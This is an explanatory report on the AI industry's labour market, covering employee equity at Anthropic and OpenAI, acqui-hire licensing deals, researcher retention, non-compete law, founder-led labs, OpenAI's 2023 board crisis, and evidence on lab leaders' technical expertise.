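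Companies generally record share awards in their accounts at their value when granted, so this expense leaves out most of what employees have gained since. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports from the filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other awards. At the offering price of $83, these were worth around $235 billion, or $44 million for each current employee. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because people who joined early hold far more, and many of the awards probably have not vested. Cameron also cites an outside estimate that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each. That is consistent with the total, but the filings cited do not show how the awards are divided among employees.

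OpenAI has published less. Its stock compensation in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Quartz notes that the figure came from projections OpenAI had shown to investors. A Journal comparison reposted by Low (2026) put stock pay at 46.2% of OpenAI's projected revenue for the year. Particle.news gives about 6% as typical for large technology companies before they went public.

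Accounts filed in Britain provide a partial check on the investor projection. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's UK subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £87.3 million on wages and £168 million on share awards. The share awards averaged about £1.5 million per person, or roughly $2 million. The British office may employ a larger proportion of researchers than the company as a whole, so this average is compatible with the investor projection, which looks believable.

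Evidence about Meta's offers in 2025 is much weaker. In June of that year, Altman said Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Ning reports that Ben Mann of Anthropic confirmed such offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value at stake, while Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the sum combined different kinds of pay. These accounts can all be partly right if Meta offered a few people $100 million or more in shares over several years, with conditions. Altman also had a reason to describe the offers as he did, because he was trying to persuade his staff that Meta was recruiting mercenaries.

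The reported value of a large pay package is best treated as a maximum. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth over $1 billion and left after a year, in September 2026. If the package vested over several years, as these usually do, the researcher never received most of that money.

Some reported pay figures are little more than hearsay. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) repeats the investor Jason Calacanis's claim on a podcast that a new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million in equity over four years. The graduate is unnamed, and one offer described by one investor is poor evidence about the market. In China, ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts top annual pay at 20 million yuan ($2.8 million), while 智能涌现 reports that a handful of people at each company earn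 more than 100 million yuan. Both rely heavily on recruiters, and the fivefold gap between their figures suggests that neither is a reliable guide to pay at the top of the market.

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic had 300 employees and OpenAI had 770 in late 2023. Anthropic's workforce has since grown almost eighteenfold. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI planned to expand from about 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of the year.

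### Hiring a whole team through a licence

A large company can also recruit a start-up's best researchers all at once without buying the start-up. It hires the founders and the people they choose, and pays the start-up to license its technology. The start-up passes much of the payment on to its shareholders and continues with the remaining staff. In its deal with Scale AI, Meta bought shares instead. The payments below are press-reported amounts.

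| Deal | Payment | Who moved | Who stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | A small team under a new chief executive |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 others | About 100 people |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | About $14.3 billion for 49% of the company | Alexandr Wang and a few colleagues | Around 1,400 people |
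| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 others | About 250 people |

Investors did well out of these deals. Even Inflection's backers reportedly got their money back with a modest profit, although the company had found few customers. The researchers who moved received new pay packages as well as the value of their old shares. Other employees' payouts depended on whether their equity had vested and whether the founders had negotiated for them. Ning warns that ordinary employees' options can end up worthless in such deals.

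Employees can lose out when a larger company hires a start-up's leaders without buying the whole business, as happened at Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, which would normally have paid every employee with vested shares. The agreement lapsed, and Google hired Windsurf's leaders the same day. Staff who had joined in the previous year reportedly got nothing from Google's payment. Three days later Cognition, a rival start-up, bought what remained and gave all the employees a share of the proceeds. Within weeks it had dismissed 30 of them and offered the other 200 or so money to leave. At Scale AI, employees with vested equity shared in Meta's payment, but Scale cut 200 jobs a month later.

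This structure may also avoid an antitrust review. American law requires buyers to notify antitrust officials of large purchases of voting shares or assets, and usually to wait 30 days before completing them. Hiring someone is not an acquisition of assets. Nor, in general, is taking a non-exclusive licence, since the seller can still use the technology and license it to others. Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI carried no votes. Officials can still challenge such a deal afterwards, but by then the team has moved, and a court can hardly order researchers to return to their old employer.

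Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, because the people and their know-how amounted to a business. It then cleared the deal because it found little effect on competition. In the United States, Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the Justice Department was looking into Google's arrangement with Character.AI, and Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC would examine such deals. Companies also have an innocent reason to structure deals this way, since a conventional takeover can take months and a research team with better offers may not wait.

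Researchers hired through a licensing deal can leave while the licence is still in force. Shazeer was the main reason Google paid $2.7 billion in one such deal, and he left for OpenAI about two years later.

### How long researchers stay and where they go

The investment firm SignalFire published the most widely quoted retention figures in May 2025. It used a database of career profiles to measure the share of new employees still at a company after two years, which was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. The retention figures cover people who joined in 2023 or earlier, when Anthropic had at most a few hundred employees. They predate both Meta's recruitment drive and most of Anthropic's growth.

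Ning gives more recent figures from People in AI, which tracks researchers' careers. Over one year Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785. Meta may have spent heavily to end up with about the same number of researchers, though the new ones could well be better. Calculating a departure rate would require knowing how many research scientists Meta had at the start. Some departures were also involuntary, since Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025.

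The same data put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at only 0.8 years, which is about what growth alone would produce. The number of researchers grew by about 150% over the year. If 100 researchers become 250 and nobody leaves, 150 of the 250 have been there for less than a year. If those 150 arrived at a steady pace, the median tenure would be 0.83 years. The figure that People in AI found is therefore very little evidence of whether researchers want to stay.

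ChinaTechNews reports that more than 100 senior staff left large Chinese internet companies in a year. It also reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, ByteDance's model-building group, about 30 of them for its competitor Tencent. The numbers passed through two other Chinese news outlets before reaching ChinaTechNews, and they include only moves that journalists noticed. They also aren't adjusted for company size. ByteDance employs far more AI researchers than most of its rivals, so it would lose more people even if its staff were just as content.

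All these sources probably miss some moves and misdate others, because people update their profiles late or never. Job titles are also little help in classifying staff, because OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their researchers "member of technical staff".

### Rules and lawsuits that restrict moves

California, where most of the American laboratories have their main offices, has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, so a researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Since 2024, state law has also barred employers from trying to enforce non-competes signed outside California. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this freedom helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston, because ideas spread as engineers changed jobs. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationally in 2024, but a court in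 Texas blocked the rule and the agency later gave up defending it.

British courts enforce non-compete clauses that they find reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used clauses of six months to a year to stop some staff in London from joining rivals, while continuing to pay them. In that time a researcher's knowledge of current methods goes out of date, and some employers won't wait. For Google, the delay protects its methods and costs less than matching an American offer.

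Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior and technical staff if the employer pays compensation. These agreements have evidently not stopped researchers from moving between the big companies, perhaps because a new employer can cover the cost of a dispute.

Where non-competes are void, a company can still sue over trade secrets, but it has to show that someone took or used specific confidential information. California courts will not assume that a person will inevitably disclose secrets in a similar new job, so knowledge a researcher remembers is much harder to protect than files they download. 智能涌现 reports that some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews before they have resigned.

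In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not plausibly shown that OpenAI encouraged them to take secrets or used any they took. Even a weak suit can discourage engineers from leaving, because defending against it can mean a year of legal fees.

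### Raising money on a reputation

A well-known researcher who resigns can also start a company. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within about three months of its launch in 2024. The table lists early funding rounds as the companies or the press reported them.

| Laboratory | Best-known founder and former employer | Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
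| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, OpenAI | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Humans& | Andi Peng, Anthropic | January 2026 | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | March 2026 | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, Google DeepMind | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion |

None of these companies was selling a product when it raised the money. The founders sold roughly a tenth to a quarter of their companies, a normal share for a start-up, but at hundreds of times the normal price.

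Investors have a financial reason to back such laboratories. If one in twenty became the next Anthropic, the gain would pay for the other nineteen. Whole-team hires also limit the losses, because a large company may pay billions for the researchers even if their laboratory never sells anything, and holders of preferred shares are repaid first. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, a year after it was founded. Sutskever refused to sell, and Meta hired the startup's chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead.

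A young laboratory can lose much of its senior staff in the same market. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders in the year to the end of July 2026, according to 新智元. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI announced their return less than an hour after Murati announced that Zoph was leaving. Lilian Weng resigned on 27 July, citing exhaustion, and two days later 新智元 and others reported that she would lead research at OpenAI on AI that improves itself. Someone can be worn out by running a start-up and still want to do research, so the move does not contradict her stated reason for resigning, although 新智元 treats the contrast as comic.

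xAI's losses were greater. Eleven people founded it with Musk in 2023, and press reports indicate that all eleven had left by the end of March 2026, most of them in the previous three months. One of them, Ross Nordeen, later joined Anthropic. Musk said in February that a reorganisation had required parting ways with some people, so at least some of the departures were probably his decision.

### What turnover says about a leader

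People leave good managers because of money, illness, a new idea or a shorter commute. At a frontier laboratory, outside offers are so large that even a contented team will lose members. Outsiders can learn more from a departure when the person gives up a lot of unvested equity, has no better-paid job to go to, or leaves at the same time as several teammates. The reasons people give publicly also help, but outsiders need to examine these separately because contracts and friendships affect what people are willing to say.

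xAI's record is still hard to explain by the market alone, because every laboratory faced the same market and no other well-known one lost all of its leader's co-founders in under three years. It suggests that senior people found Musk hard to work for, or that he found them easy to replace. The timing supports another explanation as well. After the SpaceX takeover, with a listing being prepared, the founders knew that their shares would soon be easy to sell and had less reason to stay.

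Low turnover should also be interpreted with caution. The seven founders who control Anthropic's special voting share were all still at the company when it went public, more than five years after they started it. That may reflect trust in Dario Amodei, whom they had followed out of OpenAI. But each of them also had a stake worth more than $20 billion, by Cameron's account, and the share price could suffer if they left. They also had a say in controlling the company that they could not have had at a competitor.

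## How OpenAI's staff and investors reversed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Brockman chaired it, and Altman and Sutskever were the other two insiders. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. None of the outsiders owned equity in OpenAI.

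The board governed everything OpenAI did, including its commercial company, and a majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive. The directors elected their own successors, and nobody could dismiss them. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote. It could veto certain "Major Decisions", but the examples GeekWire found in a 2019 OpenAI memo are changes of structure, payments to investors, mergers and dissolution, not the choice of chief executive. Sutskever and the three outsiders therefore had enough votes to remove Altman. He was back in his job within five days, and three of the four had left the board.

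### From the vote to Altman's return

The four directors voted to dismiss Altman on Thursday 16 November and told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that evening that she would be interim chief executive. At noon on Friday, Pacific time, they told Altman and published their announcement. Murati had told Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of others.

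The directors did have examples. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes Altman telling the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Toner gave her own explanation six months after the dismissal, in an interview covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes lying, and said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Employees had not heard these accusations when they had to choose a side in November 2023.

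The directors probably stayed silent partly because a full account would have exposed Murati. According to Hagey, she had expressed doubts about Altman to directors and had helped Sutskever and Toner document his conduct. Yet she was also among the executives who told the directors at one meeting that the whole executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

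On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared papers to create a subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday the directors discussed Altman's return with him but could not agree on terms. Murati had been pressing for his reinstatement, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

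Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced overnight that Altman, Brockman and some colleagues would join Microsoft. The Information reported this at 12:17 on Monday morning and reported a staff letter at 6:49, according to timestamps listed with its *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. The letter's signatories said that unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned, they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. The first version had about 500 signatures. By the end of the day, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal four days earlier and now publicly regretted it.

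On Tuesday the argument was about who would replace the directors, and Altman asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of the candidates. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* is named after their reaction to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella later testified that he had objected to her and to a former Amazon director because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was too risky a choice, but Summers joined the board. Musk's lawyers chose which messages to put before the court, so the record is partial, but it does show that Altman consulted his biggest investor about who should supervise him.

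OpenAI announced the settlement that night. Altman returned as chief executive, and the new board consisted of Summers, D'Angelo and its chairman, Bret Taylor, who had previously chaired Twitter's board. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman stayed off the board and Taylor was to oversee an investigation. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*.

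### Why legal power was not enough

The directors controlled OpenAI's name, contracts and models, but they could not make the people who could build the next model stay. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to its technology, so those people could have continued their work elsewhere with less delay than most start-up employees would face.

An employee who resigned alone would have lost unvested equity and changed nothing. But if almost everyone left, equity in OpenAI would be worth little even to those who stayed, so employees had less to lose by signing the letter as more colleagues signed. Microsoft's offer reduced the risk further. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would cost about $25 billion to hire the whole team and match their pay and unvested equity, or roughly $32 million per employee for 770 employees. Few companies could have made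 such an offer over a weekend, although Marc Benioff of Salesforce also promised to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who applied.

Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concludes that the staff's threat to leave ended the crisis and that Nadella had forced the board to reverse its decision by guaranteeing them jobs. The order of events fits this, though the guarantee worked only because so many people were willing to take the jobs, or at least said they were.

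A planned share sale added to the pressure. According to press reports that autumn, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer for employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

Because its duty was to humanity, OpenAI's nonprofit board could in principle accept the company's collapse. In their letter, staff complained that the directors had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, so if OpenAI had collapsed, the same researchers would have continued their work at a much larger company with no nonprofit above it. Even directors who cared only about safety therefore had reason to give in.

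The board also lost possible allies by saying so little about its reasons. The executives, Shear and Nadella all asked for an explanation and did not get a satisfactory one. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella told the jury in 2026 that he never got clear answers and suspected "jealousies", and that he described the episode as "amateur city". Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, had to offer colleagues his own theory the weekend of the dismissal, which was that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman. His email is published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly asked whether the board meeting had been legal.

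It is unclear whether a better explanation would have saved the board's decision. Evidence that Altman had made misleading statements about safety reviews might have split the staff if the board had presented it on Friday, before colleagues began resigning. But the share sale and Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive. The directors would probably have needed Murati's public support and a successor whom the researchers already trusted.

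### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). The lawyers finished their investigation in March 2024, after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs, but not a full report or any of the evidence.

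According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The directors had acted too fast, without warning important partners, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to reduce management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval. The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that the old board had acted in good faith. The new board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and tightened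 its policy on conflicts of interest.

Critics objected that the review covered the events around the dismissal and not Altman's conduct as a whole. The summary confirms that the old board's announcement accurately gave its reasons, which means the directors did think Altman had not been candid, but it leaves out the central question of whether they were right. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" does little to answer that question, since a board may have good grounds to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. Altman's defenders can fairly reply that lawyers who had found serious lies would be unlikely to have chosen such mild words, but only the evidence could confirm this. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable.

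The review was supposed to explain a loss of trust, but the people who commissioned it had an interest in its result. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and Altman had proposed both of them. A finding that he had to go would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. That doesn't show that the lawyers were biased, and Smith's worry that Summers was unpredictable suggests that Summers was not a safe choice for Altman. But outsiders have to take the review's conclusion on trust.

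### What the signatures meant

OpenAI's leaders could present a letter signed by nine in ten employees as an endorsement of Altman. The best evidence that employees supported him comes from before Microsoft's offer. Pachocki and others resigned on Friday night with no guarantee of a job, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had declared their loyalty to Altman and Brockman and were threatening to leave. People who give up equity for a dismissed boss probably believe in him. But it is difficult to read every signature as an endorsement, because Murati and Sutskever also signed, and both had collected evidence against him.

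Others think employees were protecting their money. They stood to lose a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, and Microsoft evidently thought it would have to replace their equity to recruit them. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that long-serving staff with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and called colleagues late on Sunday to urge them to sign. It also reported that many employees did not want to work for Microsoft, which suggests that their threat to move there was partly a bluff. However, money does not explain the early resignations well, and recent recruits with little equity also had reasons to sign.

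Fear of OpenAI's collapse would explain the widest range of signatures. By Monday the company had lost its president and its head of research, and nobody had given the staff a reason for Altman's dismissal. An employee could distrust Altman and still conclude that only his return would keep the company together. That fear seems the best explanation for Sutskever's signature, since he wrote at the time that he would do everything he could to reunite the company.

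Some employees may also have signed because everyone could see who had not. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* recalls a declaration in communist Czechoslovakia that people were afraid not to sign in public. OpenAI's employees risked far less, but by Monday Altman looked quite likely to become their boss again. A secret ballot would have been much better evidence of what they thought of him, but the letter does show that very few were willing to defend the board openly.

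### The dispute over Brockman's political donations

In 2026 OpenAI employees challenged Brockman, one of the company's leaders, over the $25 million he and his wife Anna had given to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The group had campaigned for federal law to override state AI laws and spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Some employees objected because outsiders would assume that the group spoke for OpenAI.

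Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports an employee's account of a tense meeting in May, at which staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of a company statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), which said that no outside political group spoke for the company and that the Brockmans had given the money in a personal capacity. The dispute became widely known on 2 October, when *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) described it from internal Slack messages.

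The statement's public effect was modest. It required little of OpenAI, and Leading the Future and its affiliates still had tens of millions of dollars to spend. Transformer questioned whether the statement was complete. Lehane had advised on setting up the group, and the head of an affiliated organisation had written in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever funded it or its affiliates. Some employees welcomed the statement, but others evidently wanted more. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that by July seven current employees had given a rival super PAC that supports stricter safety rules more than $215,000, which is less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans gave.

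The employees may have had more effect on OpenAI's own lobbying. After they complained about its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, OpenAI dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger bill. The timing suggests the complaints helped, although the company also faced outside pressure.

Employees can evidently win concessions without organising a walkout, at least when their demand is easy to meet and their complaint would embarrass the company. The threat of resignations remains, since any of them could find another job quickly. But this influence does little to protect individuals. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust", while the three accused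 it of putting corporate interests before safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. They also wrote that 394 employees had signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier, which took its key term from Wang. That was more than half as many people as signed the letter for Altman in 2023, but OpenAI had grown so much that the petition's signatories made up less than a tenth of its staff.

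## What is known about founders' technical expertise

Researchers can judge for themselves whether the person running their laboratory understands the work, but outsiders have to rely on the public record. Outsiders also need to decide which abilities they are looking for, because people use "technical" for at least four, and a leader can have some without the others.

A research contribution is a new result or method. Engineering turns it into a working system, which at a frontier laboratory means keeping many thousands of chips running for months. Judgement about research directions means choosing which ideas are worth funding before anyone knows whether they will work. Running a technical organisation means hiring the right people, settling their disagreements and dividing the compute among them.

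In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far better than rival programs. Its authors were Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton later joked that "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work", and that he himself got the Nobel Prize. He was crediting Sutskever with judgement and Krizhevsky with engineering, a distinction that the list of authors does not show.

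### What papers, degrees and code can show

The first author of an AI paper has usually done most of the work, and the last has often supervised it, but there are many exceptions. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a speech recognition paper from the Chinese company Baidu, lists its more than 30 authors alphabetically, so Dario Amodei's name comes first.

Statements of who did what are more useful. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 model, has 31 authors, with Amodei last. According to its contribution statement, he designed and led the research, helped to build the training system and ran some of the experiments. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) lists about 280 people, including Greg Brockman as infrastructure lead for the main training run. Sam Altman, Mira Murati and Sutskever appear under "additional leadership", which does not specify what they did. Laboratories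 write these statements about their own staff and may give senior people generous credit, but the colleagues named alongside them would notice an outright invention.

A degree is evidence of what someone studied, usually long before current methods existed. Neither Amodei nor Demis Hassabis has a doctorate in machine learning. Code would be better evidence of engineering skill, but laboratories keep most of theirs private, and the code that made some of these leaders famous is 20 or 30 years old.

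| Leader | Education | Main public evidence | Ability it mostly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Doctorate in physics, Princeton | Led the GPT-3 research | Research, engineering, judgement |
| Demis Hassabis | Degree in computer science, Cambridge; doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, University College London | Nobel Prize for AlphaFold; built DeepMind | Research, judgement, organisation |
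| Ilya Sutskever | Doctorate in computer science, Toronto | AlexNet; early work on machine translation | Research, judgement |
| Greg Brockman | Left Harvard and MIT | Ran engineering at the payments company Stripe; GPT-4 infrastructure | Engineering |
| Sam Altman | Left Stanford after two years of computer science | Ran Y Combinator and OpenAI | Organisation |
| Elon Musk | Degrees in physics and economics, Pennsylvania | Ran SpaceX and Tesla; xAI's data centres | Organisation, hardware engineering |
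| Mira Murati | Degree in mechanical engineering, Dartmouth | OpenAI's chief technology officer | Organisation |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Left Harvard | Wrote the first version of Facebook | Software engineering, organisation |
| Alexandr Wang | Left MIT after a year | Built Scale AI | Organisation |
| Liang Wenfeng | Master's in communication engineering, Zhejiang | Co-wrote several DeepSeek papers | Engineering, judgement |
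| Yang Zhilin | Doctorate in computer science, Carnegie Mellon | Joint lead author of Transformer-XL and XLNet | Research |

### Leaders with research records

Sutskever's record as a researcher is the easiest to establish. Fortune (2023) called him a leading expert in deep learning, and readers can check this against his papers. He co-wrote the AlexNet paper and was first author of *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), which showed that a network could translate a sentence by reading all of it and then writing out the translation. The 2014 paper has only three authors, so there is little doubt that he did much of the work.

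Hassabis is the last author of the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. According to its contribution statement, he helped manage the project, advise on it and write the paper, while David Silver and others designed the system. According to the 2021 paper on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, he and John Jumper led the research. The Nobel committee gave the two men half of the 2024 chemistry prize for this work. The prize is strong evidence of his contribution because the committee did not work for Google, but it shows little about who solved which problem.

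Amodei also did his best work with many collaborators. He shared first authorship of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Christopher Olah, and was last author of a 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences, a technique that later helped make chatbots usable. The GPT-3 paper credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, not Amodei, with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. Both men later co-founded Anthropic with him, so his company still has much of the expertise behind his most famous bet.

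Yang and Zihang Dai are credited as equal first authors of *XLNet* (2019), which introduced a language model that beat Google's BERT on 20 tests. Yang was a doctoral student at the time and had only five co-authors, so the paper is good evidence of his own ability. He also worked on *Transformer-XL* (2019), which let models use longer stretches of text. This fits the early reputation of Moonshot's Kimi chatbot for handling very long documents.

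Liang's technical expertise is harder to judge. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists him alphabetically among about 200 people, which is almost no evidence of what he contributed. He is also one of 15 authors of *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), which describes a way for models to process long texts with less computation and won a best paper award from the main conference on computational linguistics. A profile published with his July 2024 interview described him reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions like any other researcher at the company. Profiles of founders tend to be flattering, but in the interview itself Liang credited one of DeepSeek's best-known inventions, a method that saves memory when a model runs, to a young researcher's own curiosity, which he would have had little reason to mention if he were trying to exaggerate his part in the research.

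### Leaders with engineering or management records

Brockman is mainly an engineer. In a 2019 essay, he wrote that he had wanted to become a machine learning expert throughout OpenAI's first three years but had made little progress, and that he then spent several months learning the subject properly. This means he was not yet an expert in 2017 either, which matters for his later testimony about Musk.

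Zuckerberg has clearly been a capable programmer. In 2016 he wrote an assistant for his home in about 100 hours by combining existing speech and face recognition tools. That shows more practical knowledge than most chief executives have, but it doesn't require the ability to train a frontier model. Murati's public record is almost entirely managerial, though she is one of 58 authors on OpenAI's 2021 paper about writing code with AI. Several accomplished researchers, including OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman, joined her at Thinking Machines when they could have worked almost anywhere. That is better evidence of how researchers rate her, but it is weaker than it was in 2025 because four of her co-founders have since left.

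Yann LeCun, who had run Meta's research laboratory and then had to report to Wang, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Wang was young and inexperienced. He said Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know, but had no experience of doing research or of what would attract or repel a researcher. LeCun had just left to start a rival laboratory, so he was not a neutral judge, but Wang's published record supports the claim that he lacked research experience. When Zuckerberg announced the appointment, he praised Wang as a founder rather than as a researcher, calling him the most impressive founder of his generation. Zuckerberg also appointed Shengjia Zhao, one of the researchers behind ChatGPT, as chief scientist. Wang knew training data in detail from his years at Scale AI, and Zhao could supply much of the research experience he lacked.

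### Judging a leader's judgement

A decision is good evidence of judgement if the leader made it before the answer was obvious and left a record at the time. Liang's hedge fund acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips when few Chinese companies saw a reason to own so many, and before the United States restricted their export in October 2022. He may have bought them partly for trading, but they gave DeepSeek a head start over rivals that could no longer buy them.

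Emails from OpenAI's early years show how uneven founders' judgement can be. In February 2016, according to emails that OpenAI published, Musk wrote that teaching machines "concepts" didn't sound very hard and that he was surprised the field was taking so long. Sutskever replied that solving concepts would not be enough to produce AI, because several other problems would remain. Sutskever plainly knew more about the technical point, but he also wrote that huge clusters of computers mattered less than good ideas. In December 2018 Musk warned OpenAI's leaders that they would be irrelevant beside Google without billions of dollars a year. He was closer to the truth about money than Sutskever had been in 2016, although by 2018 Sutskever had become an early advocate of building larger models.

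OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection may not be fair to him. Hindsight also makes founders' expertise harder to judge. Most people who now run frontier laboratories bet on larger models and more compute, those who bet on something else are less likely to be running one, and a single correct bet could be luck.

### The testimony about Musk

Brockman testified about Musk on 5 May 2026, saying "He knows rockets, he knows electric cars," but "he did not — and does not — know AI". NBC News's *OpenAI co-founder says he feared Musk would 'physically attack' him* adds that Brockman did not believe Musk would spend enough time on AI to become good at it.

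Brockman's main example of Musk's lack of AI knowledge was a demonstration of an early language model. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me,’ OpenAI’s Greg Brockman* reports that the researcher Alec Radford showed Musk a chatbot and Musk disliked its answers. Musk kept calling it stupid and told the researchers that children on the internet could do better. Brockman testified that the episode dismayed one early employee so much that he nearly left the industry. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the co-founders concluded Musk lacked the patience to run the company.

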